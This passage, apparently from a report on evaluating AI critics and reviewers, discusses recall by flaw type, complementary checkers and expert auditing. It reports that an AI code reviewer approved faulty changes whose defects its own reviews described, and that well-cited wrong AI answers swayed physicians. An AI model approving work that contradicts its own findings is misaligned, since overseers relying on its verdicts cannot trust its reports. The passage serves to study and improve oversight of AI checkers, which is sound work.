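The physicians almost always resisted wrong advice that seemed unsupported, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. But when a source appeared to back a wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small. The citations also may not have caused the whole difference, because the questions where a wrong answer looks well supported may be the hardest ones.

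CORA gives answers instead of looking for flaws, but critics present evidence in much the same way. A criticism that quotes a passage and explains what is wrong with it looks well supported even when the critic has misunderstood the passage, as o3 did with the two acid concentrations. People can also rely too much on a critic that finds nothing. Chanda and colleagues could not observe this because CORA always gave an answer.

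Relying only on a critic's verdict can also miss defects that the critic found. According to *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 approved 28 faulty code changes at high effort, and in 16 of those cases its review described the defect. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as something the task didn't require. A person who read the reviews could have caught those defects, but a system that automatically merged approved changes would have let them through.

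### Practices the evidence supports

Testers should report recall by type of flaw, because an overall figure of 60% doesn't show which kinds of flaw remain after repairs. It would be useful to group flaws by what a reader has to do to find them, such as checking a line of algebra, comparing distant passages, looking up a cited paper, noticing an omission or knowing when a method applies. Results on planted errors support separating the types. In Litvak's test, the commercial reviewing tool Refine.ink was among the best systems at finding statistical errors and among the weakest on causal inference. Testers should also vary how obvious the errors are. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest systems missed most errors even when they were blatant.

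An evaluation of AI critics needs enough examples of each type of flaw. If a critic finds 15 of 50 deep flaws, its recall is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With only 10 examples, the margin is nearly 30 points, which is too wide to compare two critics.

Before deploying a critic for its own analyses, a company could run paired tests on past reports with known flaws, making a repaired copy and a reworded copy of each. High recall on the flawed originals is of little use if the critic also objects to the repaired copies. The company should test with the same model, instructions and tools that it plans to deploy, since changing any of these can greatly alter the results, and it should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

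**Checkers with different strengths can catch more flaws together.** In the invented example, suppose the second critic has the opposite profile, finding 30% of surface flaws and 90% of deep ones. Its average recall is still 60%, but the two critics together now miss only 7 flaws instead of 25. A team should choose a second checker for its ability to find flaws the first one misses, rather than for its overall score or its maker. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink found fewer errors than several general models, but it found more of the errors missed by the best one than any other system did. It cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5, so whether finding the extra errors is worth the price depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

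The surest way to make checkers' errors differ is to give one checker a tool or information the others lack. Running a program can expose a bug that every reader overlooked, and a proof checker will not accept a step just because it looks familiar. A critic that opens the cited papers can catch false citations that a critic working from memory cannot. Adding another chatbot that reads the same text may help, but the team should measure how much before counting it as an independent check.

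**Expert time is most useful where critics are weak.** After two critics of the original kind have checked them, the invented reports still contain half a surface flaw and 24.5 deep ones. An expert who can find half of the flaws she looks for would catch about 12 by looking for deep ones and almost none by rechecking the surface. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of human and AI reviews suggests that experts can add most on a paper's novelty, scope and other matters that concern the work as a whole. People wrote 80% of the comments on these matters, but only 39% of all comments.

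Experts should also examine some of the work before they see the critic's report. The contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, whereas someone who starts without a draft has to search for flaws herself. This recommendation is an inference from one trial, and a team could test it by having some experts start with the report and others without it.

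Experts have to spend some of that time on work that the critics approved. Suppose a critic flags 100 of 1,000 reports and experts read only those 100. They can measure the critic's precision but not its recall. If they also read 50 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find serious flaws in 5, roughly 90 of the approved reports are probably seriously flawed. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be from about 30 to 200. Experts miss flaws too, so the estimate is likely to be low.
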